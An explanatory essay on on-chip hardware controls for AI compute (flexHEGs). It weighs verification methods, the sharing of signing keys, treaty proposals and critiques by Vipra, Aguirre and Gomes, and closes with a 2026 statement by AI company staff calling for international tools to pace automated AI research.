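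Estimates of how long the work would take differ widely. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of a flexHEG in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Ansari, relying on an earlier report, estimates 18 months to four years for development and four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use, for a total of six to eight years or more. These estimates are compatible because a device that works in testing in 2028 would not affect the millions of chips already installed. Six to eight years from Ansari's paper would be 2032 to 2034. He thinks the leverage that comes from having only a few advanced chipmakers could fade by about 2032 if things go badly and 2036 if they go well.

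Some of the checking needs no new chips. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three of which are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. Two others use external devices that read the traffic between chips or measure their power use, and the sixth is built into the chip. The researchers believe that each layer could eventually provide useful evidence by itself, but that cheats could probably get around the technical ones for now. Petrie and colleagues concede that simpler methods might make flexHEGs unnecessary if the main states trusted one another enough.

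### Who writes the rules, and who can change them

David Dalrymple, who had the original idea for flexHEGs, wanted to settle this question in advance. In his version, the first set of rules would limit all later ones, so that no update could make a chip report to the authorities. No government would need to know who owned a chip. He and his three co-authors now think this is probably not feasible, at least in early versions. Engineers would have to define a "backdoor" precisely enough for a chip to recognise one, and put that definition in firmware that nobody could change, so it would have to be right the first time. They also see little guarantee that the people with power over the rules would agree to limit themselves.

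Without a limit on what updates can change, whoever signs them can change the rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install new firmware every three months or stop working. Regular updates are the only practical way to fix security flaws, but they would also let the signers turn a cap on giant training runs into a cap on modest ones within a few months. Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining was a small precedent for this kind of lasting control.

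Sharing the keys among several states is the main safeguard against one government taking control. If n states hold keys and k of them must sign each update, any k of them can change the rules, and any n − k + 1 can block a change. If three of five states must sign, three governments could impose a rule on the other two. If all five must sign, any one of them could block every update, including an urgent repair. If chips need regular licences to keep running, a state that can block a renewal can switch them off, which gives it a great deal of power over hospitals and banks that use AI and over any country that holds no key.

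Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only states with certified oversight of AI could import advanced chips. This would be an effective incentive, because only one to three companies in the world carry out some of the steps in making the chips. But importing countries might have little choice about joining, so their consent would not be very free. The nuclear treaty let five states keep their weapons, and an agreement drafted by the states that make chips could similarly favour those states.

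A single mistake could also stop many chips at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in one day. If every large AI system accepted the same signed firmware, an error in it could cause a similar failure, as could an attacker who stole enough signing keys.

Petrie and colleagues propose to address both dangers with a baseline of permitted uses that no authority could take away, which they compare to a bill of rights. A chip whose licence had expired could still do certain work, such as running approved models or working in a group too small to be dangerous. This would protect most users from a hostile regulator. But since nobody could force owners to update the baseline, any loophole in it would be permanent. Approval also could not be withdrawn from a model that turned out to be more dangerous than anyone had realised.

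Researchers have a particular reason to worry about surveillance, since anyone who reads a detailed log of a laboratory's computing can see what it is trying before it publishes. Privacy-preserving proofs would help by showing an inspector only that a run stayed under the cap. They work for simple quantities such as the number of operations, but a device may be unable to decide by itself on vaguer questions such as whether a model is safe, and an inspector would then have to read the detailed records. A group with eight GPUs would probably fall under the baseline and notice little. Britain's Isambard-AI, with 5,448 chips, would need about a year and a half to reach 10²⁶ operations at H100 speeds, so the cap would hardly restrict it, but its researchers might still have to account for everything they ran.

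Petrie and colleagues also point out that a device that only verifies, and can't block anything, gives states no new coercive power. But a government that could easily demand signed records from every data centre would probably demand them more often. Even so, verification without enforcement seems the better place to start, because an abusive government would then have to act against people openly, through its courts or police, rather than simply letting a licence expire. Verification alone could not stop a group that does not care about punishment, though, and the researchers think AI might one day make such groups very dangerous.

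### The case against on-chip controls, and the case for them

Jai Vipra argues in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* (2024) that governments should not build such controls. Her article, published in the peer-reviewed Oxford journal *St Antony's International Review*, responds to proposals that the United States require controls as a condition of export. She expects function creep, in which a tool introduced for one purpose spreads to others, as when police acquire facial recognition to find missing children and then use it for mass surveillance. She also thinks temporary licences would let chipmakers and governments decide who may train which models, in a market that already has few competitors.

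Vipra's most important objection is that nobody could check whether the United States was also making chips without the controls, or had kept a secret way into the chips that had them. Supporters claim that verifiable chips would make agreements between states possible, but she cites international relations research which finds that trust comes before agreements and does not result from them. She also argues that the controls would encourage other countries to develop their own chips, as China has done, and that the monitoring would remain even if the original purpose failed.

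FlexHEGs partly address this objection, because open designs and shared keys would make a backdoor harder to hide, and inspectors in chip factories could look for unmonitored production. But Petrie and colleagues admit that any state able to make chips could gradually leave an agreement by making ordinary ones. The claim that trust must come first seems too strong. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban missile crisis led the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate fairly quickly while they were still rivals. Fear was enough to start talks, and verification then reduced how much trust they needed. Vipra's argument is strongest against controls that one country imposes on others, as most chip rules so far have been.

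Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues for hardware controls in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*. He believes that people could not control a superintelligent AI, and that governments should therefore prevent one from being built. He proposes limiting the total computing that goes into any model's output to 10²⁷ operations, which would take about 290,000 H100s working for 100 days. He also proposes limiting a system's speed to 10²⁰ operations per second, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. Chips could enforce these limits by connecting only to others on an approved list and by requiring a new licence after a set amount of computing.

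Aguirre mainly argues that the scheme is practical. Like Sastry, Heim and their colleagues, he thinks chips are easier to control than software, and he adds that only a few large companies would have to cooperate. Phones already lock themselves when stolen and accept only approved operating systems. He says the relevant chips already contain what a first version of the scheme needs. That is plausible for companies that obey the law, but Ansari's review suggests it is much too optimistic for a rival state.

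Aguirre accepts that the plan would provoke objections about privacy and surveillance and become harder to maintain. As chips get faster, the same limits will apply to smaller groups of them, and better algorithms may require lower limits. This supports Vipra's worry more than Aguirre acknowledges. Controls that begin with a few giant companies could reach universities and small firms within a decade or two because the technology improved, even if nobody abused them.

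Countries outside the main AI powers do not all want the same thing. Vipra wrote her article while a fellow at a Brazilian law school. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). He notes that most countries cannot train large models, so they depend on models that others publish for anyone to download. If rich countries restrict those models as too dangerous, poorer ones will have to rent AI from foreign companies. Gomes would rather let the models circulate and put the safeguards in the chips, overseen by an international body similar to the nuclear inspectorate. This would give poorer countries more than export controls do, provided they had a real vote in that body. It would do little about small models that run on a laptop, and Gomes acknowledges that older hardware and civil liberties are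 unsolved problems.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. A slightly later count put the number of signatures above 1,200 (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

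The staff's statement asks only for the ability to slow AI down, but some coverage made the request sound stronger. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, wrote that the staff had urged the government to slow AI down. Anthropic welcomed the statement, OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and Meta declined to comment.

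The statement does not mention chips or other hardware, and neither do the signatories' comments reported by The Decoder. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing such mechanisms themselves. A flexHEG would count as a technical tool of the kind they asked for, but so would outside audits or shared reporting rules, so their signatures do not show support for on-chip limits.

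A cap on training runs would also only partly address their concern. Automated research would consist largely of AI agents writing code and running many experiments, each using far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the cap would delay the final training of a new model but not the work that led to it. To slow that work, governments would have to limit how much computing a company uses for research, and Ansari finds almost no proposals for governing the use of finished models. A model does the same kind of arithmetic whether it is writing code for a customer or to train its own successor. The guarantee processor could count the operations in both cases, but an inspector would have to find out from the company which operations were for research.
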